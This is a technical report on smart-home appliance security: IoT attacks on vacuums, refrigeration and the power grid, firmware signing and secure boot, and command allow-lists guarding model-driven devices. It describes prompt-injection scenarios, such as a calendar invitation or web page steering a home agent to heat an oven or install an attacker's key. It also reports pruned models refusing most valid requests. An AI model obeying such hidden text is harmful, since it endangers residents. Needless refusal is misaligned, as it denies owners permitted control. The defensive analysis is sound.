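Azdoufal made the discovery with help from an AI coding assistant, which he used to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. According to an opinion column published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the assistant was Claude Code. Its language model helped with programming and did not interpret household commands. The servers would have accepted the same token from a program written by hand, although without the assistant he might have needed longer or given up.

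Azdoufal didn't exploit the access but took his findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI. The company told Popular Science that it had resolved the problem, according to *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* reports that DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January and issued updates on 8 and 10 February. Those updates left at least two weaknesses open, one of which let someone view the video without the PIN.

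The physical hazard was small because a robot vacuum is light and slow and usually has sensors that stop it at walls and stairs. The larger harm would have been to privacy, since those sensors do not limit what the camera can record.

### The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026

Overnight on 11 October 2026, refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets began to heat up. The Korea Times' *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food* (2026) reported that units at about 150 Intermarché stores were at 50 °C for six hours and the chain threw away all the affected food. Counts of affected stores vary. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) counted at least 300 stores for Intermarché and its Netto brand and more than 100 for Coopérative U, while Cox Media Group's *Hackers target freezers,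 cold storage in cyberattacks* (2026) cited an Associated Press figure of 700 supermarkets in total. Intermarché's chief executive put the losses at tens of millions of euros nationwide in one day.

The attackers seem to have used the defrost function, which every freezer needs. Ice builds up on the cooling coils, so the controller periodically stops the cooling and warms them, often with an electric heater. Tom's Hardware's *'Unprecedented' Cyberattack cripples supermarket fridges across Europe as hackers activate automatic defrosting* reported that defrosting, which normally runs for two hours a day, had become continuous. According to Cox Media Group's summary of Le Monde's account, the attackers lengthened the cycle from one hour to eight, which kept the alarms from going off. It makes sense for a controller to allow some warming during a defrost, because otherwise the alarm would sound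 every time. The attackers could exploit that allowance by making the defrost last longer.

The manager of an Intermarché in Gradignan, in south-western France, thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m., but nobody knew until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. According to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, the cold room had reached 50 °C and set off the sprinklers. The sprinklers worked as designed, so the shop had water damage as well as spoiled food. Paris prosecutors also reported fires, though their investigation had yet to establish a link with the attack. None of these reports explains how the fires started, but defrost heaters that ran for hours are a plausible cause.

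A second wave came on the night of 1 November. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* counted at least eight countries. At about 2 a.m., somebody set a Stockholm grocer's freezers to 50 °C, and everything was ruined by the time staff found out hours later. A Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat in refrigerators that had reached only 18 °C. According to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), somebody set a butcher's refrigeration unit in Athens to 150 °C. Employees noticed when they arrived at 4 a.m., and a technician regained control after two hours. The meat was unharmed despite the most extreme setting of the three, probably because somebody noticed in time.

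The known weaknesses were old. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French fridges were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the controllers, said most were older products that no longer received updates. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* noted that nobody had publicly established the exact method used in either wave. Experts interviewed after the second wave saw no sign of AI, and Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace added that the techniques didn't require it. None of the reports mentions a language interface on the controllers.

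Two months before the first wave, the security company Claroty had published flaws in two widely used controllers. Food & Drink Business reported that an attacker could manipulate the cooling while the system continued to show normal temperatures. An owner who checked the display, or asked an assistant connected to it, would then be told that the temperature was normal. A cheap thermometer with its own sensor, battery and alarm would still show the real temperature. This applies to kitchen freezers as well as supermarket ones, and the thermometer is easier to fit at home.

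### A million heaters at once

A heater that comes on unexpectedly may be harmless in each home but still do harm if many others come on at the same time. A million two-kilowatt heaters switched on together draw two gigawatts, about as much as two large power-station units produce.

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Its generators spin at a speed tied to the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand jumps, the extra energy comes at first from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Reserve plants and batteries then raise their output. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest, which engineers call load shedding. If that fails, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and a blackout can follow.

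In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) were among the first to examine how an attacker might use hijacked appliances to cause such a jump. They assumed that an air conditioner draws one kilowatt, a space heater 1.5, an oven four and an electric water heater five. In a small model grid, a 30 per cent rise in demand made every generator disconnect. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1 per cent rise led to 263 line failures and cut off 86 per cent of demand. They estimated that this attack would need about 210,000 air conditioners, or one each in 1.5 per cent of Polish households.

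A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, reached a much less alarming result. They simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points and detailed protective equipment. A 1 per cent rise in demand, or 823 megawatts, lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 hertz and triggered no protection. A 10 per cent rise, which would take more than eight million air conditioners, caused the grid to shed 5 per cent of its load about two and a half seconds after the attack began, but did not cause a blackout. Their most powerful attacks could split the grid into separate islands.

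Huang and colleagues gave two main reasons for the difference. First, Soltan and colleagues had left load shedding out of their simulation of the small grid. When Huang and colleagues added it to the same model and raised demand by 15 per cent, load shedding prevented a blackout. Second, grids have to survive the sudden loss of their largest component. Texas, for example, carried reserves of at least 2,700 megawatts, while 1 per cent of its peak demand was about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues argued that if a 1 per cent rise in demand could bring down the Polish model, the model didn't meet that basic requirement.

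The 2019 study's reassuring conclusion assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), which shares an author with that study, found that a well-informed attacker succeeded much more often in simulation, and with fewer devices. Attackers without such knowledge still failed in most cases.

The effect of a sudden two-gigawatt rise in demand depends on the grid. In the North American study, it would be about 2.4 per cent of the load, between the rise that triggered nothing and the one that led to load shedding. Britain looks more exposed. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) modelled the British grid with about 40 gigawatts of demand and found that load shedding began at a sudden rise of about 1.03 gigawatts, or 514,000 two-kilowatt heaters. Adding 500 megawatts of fast-acting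 batteries raised the threshold to about 1.54 gigawatts. The two gigawatts drawn by a million heaters would exceed both thresholds, and the grid would disconnect some homes to protect the others.

In April 2023, Sweden suddenly lost 2,130 megawatts of generation by accident. The frequency fell from 50.1 to 49.3 hertz and recovered without automatic load shedding, which starts at 48.8 hertz (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025). Their paper, *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, fits a formula to simulated attacks in which the lowest frequency is 49.92 hertz minus 0.06 hertz for each percentage point of generation that the attack represents. Two gigawatts is a little over 11 per cent of Sweden's average generation, so the formula gives a low of about 49.2 hertz, a serious disturbance but similar to the one the grid survived in 2023.

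Their concern is mainly about the future. Remotely adjustable equipment in Sweden, including heat pumps, car chargers and large batteries, had an estimated capacity of 1,747 megawatts for 2025 and was forecast to reach 8,000 by 2030. Over half of the 2030 figure is hydrogen production, so the total is a poor guide to what household appliances alone could do. For Germany, *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) calculated that an attacker would need between about 507,000 and 1.8 million car chargers to reach thresholds of 3.45 to 12 gigawatts. Reaching the lower threshold would take about 1.7 million two-kilowatt heaters.

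Someone who sends calendar invitations one at a time would struggle to control a million heaters. It is easier to imagine a similar effect from a fault at a company whose servers control appliances in millions of homes, or from a popular stored rule that switches heaters on at exactly six o'clock. On a cold evening, many of those heaters would already be running, which would reduce the jump in electricity demand.

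This needs a different safeguard from a thermal fuse, because every heater is working normally. Maksud and Lakshminarayana compared a sudden 1.54-gigawatt rise in demand with the same rise in three steps over five seconds. With the stepped rise, the frequency took 85 seconds to reach the load-shedding threshold instead of 28, which leaves nearly another minute to respond. They suggest building delays into smart devices. A short random delay in each heater would be barely noticeable in a home, and it would spread out the rise even if the command was malicious.

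### What interlocks can't prevent

If the hardware prevents every dangerous state, the language interface is irrelevant to safety, because it doesn't matter whether a command came from the owner, a stranger or a model's error. For overheating, this is a good argument. A thermal fuse opens at the same temperature whether the cause is a welded relay or a hostile invitation, and manufacturers have decades of experience with such parts. But interlocks occasionally fail, so a language model could still add some risk by starting heaters more often when nobody is home to smell smoke.

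The argument is much weaker when the harm comes from a device doing its normal job. In a household freezer, a thermal cut-off can stop the defrost heater before it starts a fire, but the food will still spoil if the controller also keeps the compressor off. The appliance standards aim to prevent fire, electric shock and injury, so a freezer that lets food spoil can still pass all their tests.

Most appliances are safe once they are turned off, and a thermal fuse, wired in series with the heater, can only cut the current. But leaving the heating off in a cold house is dangerous, so the system needs a second path that can turn it on, such as a simple thermostat wired in parallel with the smart control. Many heating systems have one for frost protection, set a few degrees above freezing. That protects the pipes, but an elderly resident would need it set much higher, and the owner would then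 have to accept that no app could turn the heating off completely.

Hardware limits are even harder to design for locks, because the motor turns the same way for a resident and a burglar, and there is no temperature or water level for an interlock to detect. A manufacturer could build a lock that a remote command can close but not open, with an inside handle that always works. This would stop a hidden instruction from opening the door, but it would also stop an owner at work from letting in a child who has forgotten the key.

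## Read-only firmware and signed updates

Some of an appliance's safety limits are software, such as the temperature limit in a safety controller or the five-second limit on Animus's water pump. These limits last only until somebody replaces the firmware that contains them. A manufacturer can prevent replacement by making the firmware read-only, or can have the device accept only updates with a valid signature.

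The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has issued two guides to updating small devices, both of which are advice rather than binding standards. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (RFC 9019; Moran, 2021) describes the overall design. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT)* (RFC 9124; Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) lists what an update's manifest (the description that accompanies the firmware) should contain and the threat that each item addresses.

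### Checks that start inside the chip

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The manufacturer signs firmware with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The oven needs only the public key, so someone who takes it apart can't use what they find to sign their own firmware.

A program inside the oven has to do the checking, and an attacker who could replace that program could remove the check. The chain of checks therefore has to start with code that nobody can change. Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* describes such a chain, called secure boot, on the company's ESP32-H2 chip. Each time the chip powers up, it runs a small program in its read-only memory (ROM), which the chip's maker fixed during manufacture. The ROM program checks and starts a bootloader, a somewhat larger program in flash memory, which then checks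 and starts the application, the firmware that runs the oven.

To make the chip accept only its own signatures, the oven's manufacturer stores a 32-byte digest of its public key in the chip's eFuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A digest is a short value calculated from a file of any size, here with the SHA-256 function. Changing the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest. The full public key comes with the firmware, and the chip accepts the key only if its digest matches the one in the eFuses.

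Signature checks take little time. The ESP32-H2's ROM program verifies the bootloader's signature in about 18 milliseconds with the RSA-3072 method and 76 milliseconds with ECDSA P-256, which uses shorter keys.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose an oven runs firmware 2.4, and its manufacturer has fixed a security flaw in version 2.5. In Espressif's sample layout, the application takes up 580 kilobytes. The build software adds 60 kilobytes of padding, which brings the signed image to 640 kilobytes, or 5,242,880 bits. It then appends a 4-kilobyte signature block containing the image's digest, the public key and the signature.

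Each firmware version also has a security version, a counter separate from the ordinary version number. Developers should raise it whenever they fix a security flaw, according to the open-source project Trusted Firmware. In this example, firmware 2.4 has security version 3, firmware 2.5 has security version 4, and the oven's fuses start at 3.

| Image sent to the oven | Digest | Signature | Security version | Result |
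|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 as released | Matches | Valid | 4, with the fuses at 3 | Accepted |
| 2.5 with one bit changed | Does not match | Does not fit the altered image | 4, with the fuses at 3 | Refused |
| Genuine 2.4, sent after the update | Matches | Valid | 3, with the fuses at 4 | Refused |

When the oven receives the genuine firmware 2.5, it confirms that the public key's digest is in its fuses. It calculates the digest of the 640 kilobytes it received, compares the result with the digest in the signature block, and uses the public key to verify the signature. The security version is high enough, so the oven installs the update. Once the new firmware passes its self-test, the oven raises the counter in its fuses to 4.

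Changing one of the 5,242,880 bits normally changes about half of the digest's 256 bits, so the comparison fails. An attacker could write the new digest into the signature block, but the manufacturer's signature would not be valid for it. The attacker could sign the altered image with a different key, but that key's digest would not be in the fuses.

The genuine copy of 2.4 passes all of these checks because the manufacturer signed it. Someone might send it to bring back the flaw that 2.5 fixed. The oven refuses it only because 2.4's security version, 3, is lower than the 4 stored in the fuses.

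Keeping this counter separate from the version number lets the oven return to some earlier versions. If version 2.6 has a display bug but the same security version as 2.5, the oven can go back to 2.5. However, each increase in the counter uses up a fuse. Espressif's *Over The Air Updates (OTA)* gives a limit of 32 increases, which a manufacturer raising the counter every month would reach in less than three years.

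Moran and colleagues put the counter in the manifest instead. The device refuses any manifest with a lower number than the one it has recorded. The manufacturer can return to older firmware by signing a new manifest for it with a higher number, which an attacker without the key can't do.

Neither counter fully protects a device that has been offline. If a heater spends two years in a cupboard with firmware 2.1, an attacker can then send it version 2.3, which has a known flaw. The heater accepts the update because 2.3 is newer than 2.1. Moran and colleagues suggest giving each manifest an expiry date, but the heater needs a trustworthy clock to check it. The heater could also show the date to the owner, who can usually tell whether it has passed.

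Verifying firmware is useless if someone can swap it between the check and the moment the device runs it. *Test Apps* (2024), part of a copy of Espressif's code, records a February 2024 change that added two more checks of the security version, one just before the bootloader hands over control and another as the application starts. These checks prevent someone from substituting an older signed image just before it runs.

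### A second slot for failed updates

A device that overwrote its only copy of the firmware could stop working if the power failed halfway through. Espressif's update system therefore has at least two slots for the application. The oven keeps running version 2.4 from one slot while it writes version 2.5 to the other, and changes its record of which slot to start from only after verifying the new image. A power cut during the download leaves 2.4 intact. Two slots of 644 kilobytes take up about 1.3 megabytes of the oven's flash.

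A firmware image with a valid signature can still crash. MCUboot is an open-source bootloader for microcontrollers, and its documentation, *Bootloader*, describes a trial run for new images. The bootloader swaps in the new image and starts it, and the new firmware has to mark itself as working. If it crashes first, the bootloader restores the old image at the next restart. Espressif has a similar feature, but developers have to turn it on.

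The trial can catch only the faults that the self-test checks for. Espressif recommends a quick test, because the device also returns to the old version if it loses power before the new firmware has marked itself as working. A few seconds are enough to check that an oven can read its temperature sensor and join the Wi-Fi network, but not that it can hold 180 degrees for an hour, and testing that would mean heating an unattended oven, which is itself a hazard.

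Raising the security counter can also make the fallback slot unusable. While 2.5 is on trial, the counter in the fuses is still 3 and the oven can return to 2.4. After the counter rises to 4, the copy of 2.4 in the other slot can't start. If a serious fault appears a week later, the owner has to wait for the manufacturer to release a repaired version. Espressif suggests releasing the fix under the old security version first, making sure it works, and raising the counter in a later release.

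### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed the update's exact bytes. Normally that person works for the manufacturer and approved the release. This proof matters because the IETF describes an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", meaning that the sender can make the device run any program.

Secure boot also limits the damage a model can do. If somebody tricked a model into calling a firmware installer such as the one in xiaozhi-esp32, the device could start only an image that the key holder had signed.

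A valid signature does not show that the code is safe. Firmware 2.4 had one, but it also had a security flaw. A faulty signed update can also spread quickly. Alibaba Cloud's *Firmware Upgrade* lets manufacturers send a release to as many as 1,000 devices a minute. It requires them to test the release on a small number of devices first, and warns that success there does not guarantee success everywhere. A signed image may also be intended for another product. If a company signs its oven and dishwasher firmware with the same key, the oven must also check the model number to reject the dishwasher's firmware.

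A signature also does not show that the owner wanted the update. Moran and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a device for a feature that the manufacturer then removes. If the owner relied on that feature for safety, a genuine update could make the home dangerous. For example, an owner might rely on an air conditioner's low-temperature alert to protect a baby's room, although the manufacturer intended it only as a convenience.

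The signature also doesn't restrict how people use the firmware once it is running. An oven with genuine firmware heats up when it receives a valid command, even if the command began as a sentence in a calendar invitation. The attackers who warmed the French supermarkets' freezers seem to have used the defrost function, which legitimate firmware provides.

An update's manifest may include a description for people to read. In 2022, Moran and colleagues specified that a device must not base any decision on this text. The rule seems more important now that a home agent might read the description before deciding whether to install the update. A sentence such as "urgent, install without asking" should not affect that decision.

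### A signed interpreter with an unsigned script

Secure boot can work correctly while a device acquires behaviour that its manufacturer has never seen. With ESP-Claw, for example, a manufacturer can sign the firmware, including the interpreter that runs the model's Lua scripts. But the scripts themselves can't be part of the signed image, because ESP-Claw keeps them in a separate folder that the agent must be able to write to.

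Suppose a heater's board has no scripts, and the model saves a 300-byte script that keeps the room at 25 degrees. When the board restarts, the bootloader calculates the same digest as before the script was saved and starts the application, and the interpreter runs the script.

When a manufacturer signs an interpreter, the signature covers every script the interpreter can run. Nobody can review all those scripts in advance, so the manufacturer is really approving the interpreter's limits, such as which pins and functions a script can reach. Secure boot is still worth having because it prevents someone from installing a different interpreter without those limits, but it provides no way to tell a harmful script from a useful one within them.

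The value of a signature on a script depends on who signs it. If only the manufacturer can sign scripts, the owner can choose from a library of tested ones but can't create a new one by chatting. Espressif already lets manufacturers sign certain data areas as well as the application. However, the signature has to come from the key that signs the firmware, which a manufacturer shouldn't keep on a home hub. Espressif also describes the check as part of an update, so it wouldn't necessarily happen each time a script ran.

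The hub could instead sign whatever the model writes, using its own key. This would stop another program on the network from slipping a file into the scripts folder. It wouldn't stop an instruction hidden in a web page, because the model would write the script and the hub would sign it. A key on the owner's phone would offer more protection, since the owner would have to approve each script. But the signature would prove only that the owner pressed a button, and an owner who can't read Lua may have approved a summary that doesn't match the code.

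ESP-Claw's scripts can't load new hardware modules, so a manufacturer could keep them from controlling the heater by leaving out its module, or replace the module with a function that turns the heater on for at most an hour. Either restriction works no matter who wrote the script or how harmless it looks. Moran and colleagues suggest a related restriction, a list of which parties may write to which areas of storage. Such a list could let someone using the chat save a script but not add it to the tasks that run at startup.

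Blocking scripts from using the heater makes the device less flexible, because they can no longer keep the owner warm. But a script that has access may use the heater at a bad time. Whoever builds the firmware must also know which pin the heater is on, which is easy for a finished product and hard for a general-purpose board.

**Expiry and review.** Scripts could stop after 30 days unless the owner renewed them. This would remove the forgotten heater rule that keeps running after its author has moved out. However, expiry would not prevent a harmful script from starting a fire on its first night, and a frost-protection script could expire while the family is away in January. Expiry also needs a reliable clock. Many cheap boards lose the time when the power fails, and a device whose clock is wrong by a year could keep old scripts running or stop all scripts at once. Counting hours of operation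 would avoid this.

A reviewer, either a person or another program, reads the script before it runs and may catch mistakes such as a heater script with no command to switch the heater off. WireClaw's short rules are easy to review, but even a programmer may not see what a long Lua script does.

Restriction is the most useful of these remedies for heaters and motors because it still works when the owner has approved the wrong script and that script is far from expiring. Signing suits libraries of ready-made scripts, and expiry works well for clearing out old ones, but both are weaker against a new dangerous script that the owner asked for.

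### Firmware that nobody can change

According to the Zephyr Project, which develops an open-source operating system for small devices, unchangeable flash is the easiest way to keep unauthorized firmware off a device, but it also blocks security updates. If the oven's manufacturer had put version 2.4 in read-only memory, neither an attacker nor the manufacturer could have replaced it. The flaw fixed in 2.5 would have remained in every oven of that model for as long as it was in use.

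Read-only firmware also leaves some attacks possible. An intruder who exploits a flaw in it may be able to control the oven until the next restart without writing anything to flash. The flaw remains after the restart, so the intruder can return. If the scripts folder is still writable, Tuesday's heater script also survives as before. To prevent that, the manufacturer would have to make all of the flash read-only, and the oven would then lose its Wi-Fi password whenever the power went off.

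Read-only firmware is better suited to a short program with no network connection, such as a safety controller's. Developers can test such a program thoroughly, and it is much less likely to need a security fix than the software that handles Wi-Fi and messages. If the controller's temperature limit is wrong, though, the manufacturer has to recall the appliance or send someone to replace the chip.

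An appliance with two chips can therefore have a read-only safety controller and an updatable networked chip, but having two chips doesn't guarantee this separation. According to the IETF's guide, one processor is expected to direct the other's updates in many two-processor devices. If the networked chip can direct the safety controller's updates, the separation depends on the safety controller checking signatures itself.

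Most designs described here make only the first part of the boot chain unchangeable. MCUboot, for example, is small enough to fit in a protected section of flash, from which it checks the larger, replaceable application. But the protected code has to stay secure for as long as the appliance is used. Quantum computers may let an attacker work out the private key from the public one in RSA and ECDSA, the two signature methods the ESP32-H2 offers. In 2021 the IETF recommended that unchangeable bootloaders use signature methods designed to resist this attack, and gave about 2030 as the worst-case date for it. An oven bought in 2026 would then be four years old, and an update could not add a new signature method to its ROM.

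### Stolen keys and optional checks

Anyone who obtains the private key can sign firmware that every device trusting the key will accept. Manufacturers can keep keys in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures without revealing the key. Moran and colleagues point out that this isn't enough if an attacker takes over a server that is allowed to request signatures. Malicious software on a developer's computer could also alter the firmware before the developer signs it. In both cases, the signature would be valid even though nobody had stolen the key. Moran and colleagues present these as threats to plan for and don't estimate how often they occur.

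A manufacturer can recover from the theft of a signing key if it set up spare keys in advance. The ESP32-H2 can store the digests of three public keys. If one private key is stolen, the manufacturer signs an update with another, and the new firmware permanently revokes the stolen key. This protects only devices that install the update, so a heater stored in a cupboard would still accept firmware signed with the stolen key.

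Espressif also tells manufacturers to disable unused key slots before a device leaves the factory, because an attacker might otherwise add a key. A manufacturer that stored only one key then can't replace it if it is stolen. Storing three keys costs almost nothing extra in the factory and may allow the manufacturer to recover from a theft.

Espressif's chips can also revoke a key automatically when a signature fails to verify. The image with one changed bit wouldn't trigger this, because it fails at the digest comparison, before the chip checks the signature. The feature makes physical attacks harder, but if the chip revokes all its keys, the appliance can never start again.

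Many devices can end up running altered firmware even if no one steals a signing key, because checking signatures is optional. The IETF's guide says that every deployment must authenticate its firmware and protect it from alteration, but developers decide whether to turn the checks on. The bootloader MCUboot requires each image to contain a digest but not a signature, and the Zephyr Project notes that developers can build it without RSA or ECDSA signatures. Trusted Firmware-M's *Secure boot* describes a version of MCUboot that checks both a digest and an RSA signature. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a device checks signatures just from knowing that it uses MCUboot.

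A digest without a signature lets the device detect accidental changes, such as a bit that flips during the download. It doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can calculate a new digest for the altered image just as the manufacturer would.

Alibaba Cloud recommends "secure upgrade", which includes signature verification, but manufacturers have to switch it on for each product, and it is available only for certain chips. The form with this setting also has a "signature algorithm" field that offers MD5 and SHA256, which are both digest functions. Some products can use only MD5, for which people can deliberately create two different files with the same digest.

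Espressif offers a lighter alternative to full secure boot that checks signatures when an update arrives but not when the device starts. It would stop a model from installing unsigned firmware through the normal updater, but not someone who can write directly to flash, and Espressif generally recommends full secure boot. MCUboot can similarly record that an image passed and skip the check at later starts. This saves one to two seconds on a slow chip, but any later change to the flash goes undetected.

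Somebody buying a heater can't see any of these choices. Two heaters with the same chip and app may differ in whether a fuse is set.

### Abandoned appliances and owners' own software

Secure boot keeps working after a manufacturer stops issuing updates. The oven still runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which no longer signs any, so the firmware is in effect read-only and keeps whatever flaws it had when support ended. Danfoss said that most of its controllers involved in the refrigeration attacks were older products that no longer received updates. Laws can require a company to supply updates for some years, but ovens often outlast product lines and sometimes companies.

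Moran and colleagues advise manufacturers not to put an expiry date on the last firmware version, because a device could then refuse to install it even though no better version will follow. They also warn against identifying a manufacturer by its internet domain alone, because another company may take over the domain. If the device checks signatures, the new domain owner still couldn't install firmware on it. But anyone who buys the private key from a bankrupt manufacturer can sign updates that every appliance the manufacturer sold will accept.

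Without secure boot, owners could repair some abandoned devices themselves or install software that other people maintain. Secure boot blocks unsigned code, whether it is an owner's repair or an intruder's malicious firmware. The manufacturer chooses the keys stored in the fuses, and if the factory has disabled the unused key slots, the owner can't add one.

The two IETF documents differ on how much say the owner should have over updates. The 2021 guide expects connected devices to update automatically, without involving the user, because many have no screen and there are millions of them to fix. A year later, Moran and colleagues classed any change to a device's behaviour, even one made by the manufacturer, as a security threat unless the owner or an operator hired by the owner has approved it. Alibaba Cloud's platform installs large batches of updates silently unless the manufacturer chooses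 to ask users.

Automatic installation is the better default for security fixes, since few people would check their heater for updates and an unpatched heater can be a danger to others. It is harder to justify when an update removes a feature. Both kinds of update can carry a valid signature, so the owner depends on the manufacturer to label them honestly. The IETF's guide describes a stricter arrangement for critical equipment, in which the device refuses firmware unless both the firmware's author and the device's operator have signed it. At home, the owner would take the operator's place. The owner could then block unwanted changes, but would also miss security fixes if they ignored requests to approve updates.

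A manufacturer could also let the owner add a key. MCUboot has options that keep the keys separate from the bootloader's code, so that different parties can install them at different times. Adding a key to a household oven would have to require a physical action, such as holding down a button inside the case while the oven is disconnected from the network. Otherwise a hidden instruction might cause the model to add an attacker's key. The oven could also show a permanent notice that it runs modified firmware, so that a tenant or second-hand buyer who didn't install it would know.

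The main objection to letting owners modify the software is that a badly modified heater can set fire to the neighbours' flat as well as the owner's. This is a good reason to protect the safety controller but a weak one for locking the whole appliance, because an owner could install any software on the chip that handles Wi-Fi and conversation and the heater would still switch off at the temperature set in the safety controller.

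## Lists of permitted commands and limits on their values

Signature checks control which firmware an appliance runs, but genuine firmware still carries out any valid command. To stop a harmful one, a program has to examine the command itself. The simplest approach is to refuse any command that isn't on a fixed list, called an allow-list, and to limit the numbers in each permitted command. Ordinary code can do both by comparing names and values, so the wording of a calendar invitation can't change which commands and values it allows.

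### The model proposes and fixed code decides

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) turn this idea into a general design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They wrote it for AI agents that help with scientific research, but it works the same way for ovens. The model proposes an action by choosing from a fixed vocabulary and filling in the values. A policy checker that contains no language model, which they call a command gate, then allows or denies the proposal. If the gate allows it, a separate program translates the proposal into a real command.

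In the paper's notation, A is the finite set of actions and σ is the function that authorizes them. σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, such as who is asking, and returns either "allow" or "deny". The paper's theorem is that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny".

"Correctly implemented" covers three assumptions:

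- σ is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer.
- σ does not use a language model.
- Every route from the model to the device passes through the gate, a property called complete mediation.

The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions, because only the translating program can operate the device, and it runs only after an "allow". Making the assumptions true in a real house is harder.

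Suppose an oven's gate permits only setting the temperature, setting a timer and switching off. It allows temperatures from 65 to 230 °C, but only if somebody has pressed the remote-start button on the oven. It also blocks the oven from starting when the model has just read text from outside the household.

| Proposal | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heat to 180 °C | Owner asks, remote start is on | Allow |
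| Heat to 350 °C | Owner asks, remote start is on | Deny, because 350 is above the limit |
| Heat to 180 °C | Model has just read an invitation, remote start is on | Deny, because of the outside text |
| Unlock the front door | Any | Deny, because the action is not in A |
| Heat to 220 °C | Owner asks, remote start is on, a tea towel is touching the element | Allow |

The gate makes no error in the last row, because the owner is allowed to heat the oven to 220 degrees and the gate receives no information about a towel. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization from safety in the same way, noting that someone allowed to send email can still send a harmful message. The theorem guarantees that the device won't do anything forbidden, but permitted actions may still be harmful.

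An attacker who controls the model can choose any permitted action, so an owner should judge a list by the most harmful command on it. If the list contains only lamp commands, a successful attack is usually just annoying. If it also includes unlocking the front door, the theorem does not protect against a burglar who gets the model to propose that command.

Complete mediation is hard to maintain. A gate might check every command addressed to the heater, but a script on the same chip could bypass it by sending the heater an infrared signal, as ESP-Claw's scripts can. The gate can also act on the wrong context. If it identifies speakers by voice profile, it may mistake the owner's sister for the owner and apply the owner's permissions to her. The third row of the table works only if software outside the model records the source of each text, because a misled model could label the invitation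 as the owner's words.

Bhattarai and Vu reject the common objection that better training will make such gates unnecessary. They argue that, because a model can confuse outside text with its user's instructions, training can lower the rate of successful attacks but can't guarantee that none will succeed. This argument is weaker than it may appear, since a very small chance of failure might be acceptable for a lamp. But a gate would also add little delay if it met their target of under 50 milliseconds, which is much less than a model usually takes to answer. They propose tests for the design but report no results from them, so evidence that gates work in homes has to come from other sources.

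### Mistakes by models small enough for a home

Households would benefit from such checks even without attacks, because the models that fit on home hardware make many mistakes. In *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) tested 14 versions of open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a computer with a powerful gaming graphics card. Each model received a description of a simulated home and 390 commands. With a short prompt, the models correctly carried out 62 to 80 per cent of the commands in the most complex of three homes. A longer prompt raised the best result to 84 per cent.

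Many of the errors were harmless. With the short prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got about 23 per cent of the commands wrong, and in more than half of those cases it did nothing when it should have acted. It never named a device that didn't exist, but it chose the right setting and the wrong value in about 5 per cent of all commands. Newer models of the same size probably do better, although a typical home hub has far less computing power than Hewitt's machine.

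Developers often compress a model to fit it on cheaper hardware. One method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits. Half a billion parameters take up about a gigabyte at 16 bits each and a quarter of that at 4 bits. In *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, Birkmose, Reece and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this size to write commands for Home Assistant, an open-source program that runs smart homes. The model was right on 98.8 per cent of artificial test requests at 16 bits and 98.4 per cent at 8 bits, but only 81.7 per cent at 4 bits. The accuracy of a model three times as large fell less, from 96.9 to 90.7 per cent.

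After compression to 4 bits, the smaller model chose the wrong device more often, but it scored highest of all the versions tested on a measure of how closely a reply's meaning matches a reference answer. An owner who judged the assistant by its conversation would therefore have no warning of the errors in its commands.

Natural requests were also harder than artificial ones. Ten people aged 23 to 69 wrote 81 commands of the kind they would give at home, some vague or incomplete. The two models got 84 and 86 per cent of these right. On 60 requests involving unfamiliar devices or services, they scored 80 and 87 per cent.

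Another method, pruning, removes whole parts of a model. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's Alexa division pruned four models and then retrained each one. In seven of eight combinations of model and method, removing 10 per cent of an ordinary model reduced accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. At 50 per cent, accuracy fell by an average of 24.2 points in choosing the device, 20.7 in choosing the value and 14.5 in choosing which setting to change.

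Pruning causes more of the errors that allow-lists catch least well. If the owner asks for 21 degrees in the bedroom and the model proposes 27 in the living room, the checker would approve the command, because both heaters are on the list and both temperatures are in range.

Heavily pruned models also refused too many valid requests. An unpruned model with four billion parameters refused 7.7 per cent of the requests it could have carried out. After half of the model was pruned, it refused 56.2 per cent with one pruning method and 80.8 per cent with another. The version that refused 80.8 per cent of valid requests also refused 99.9 per cent of impossible ones, so it would have looked almost perfect in a test that used only impossible requests.

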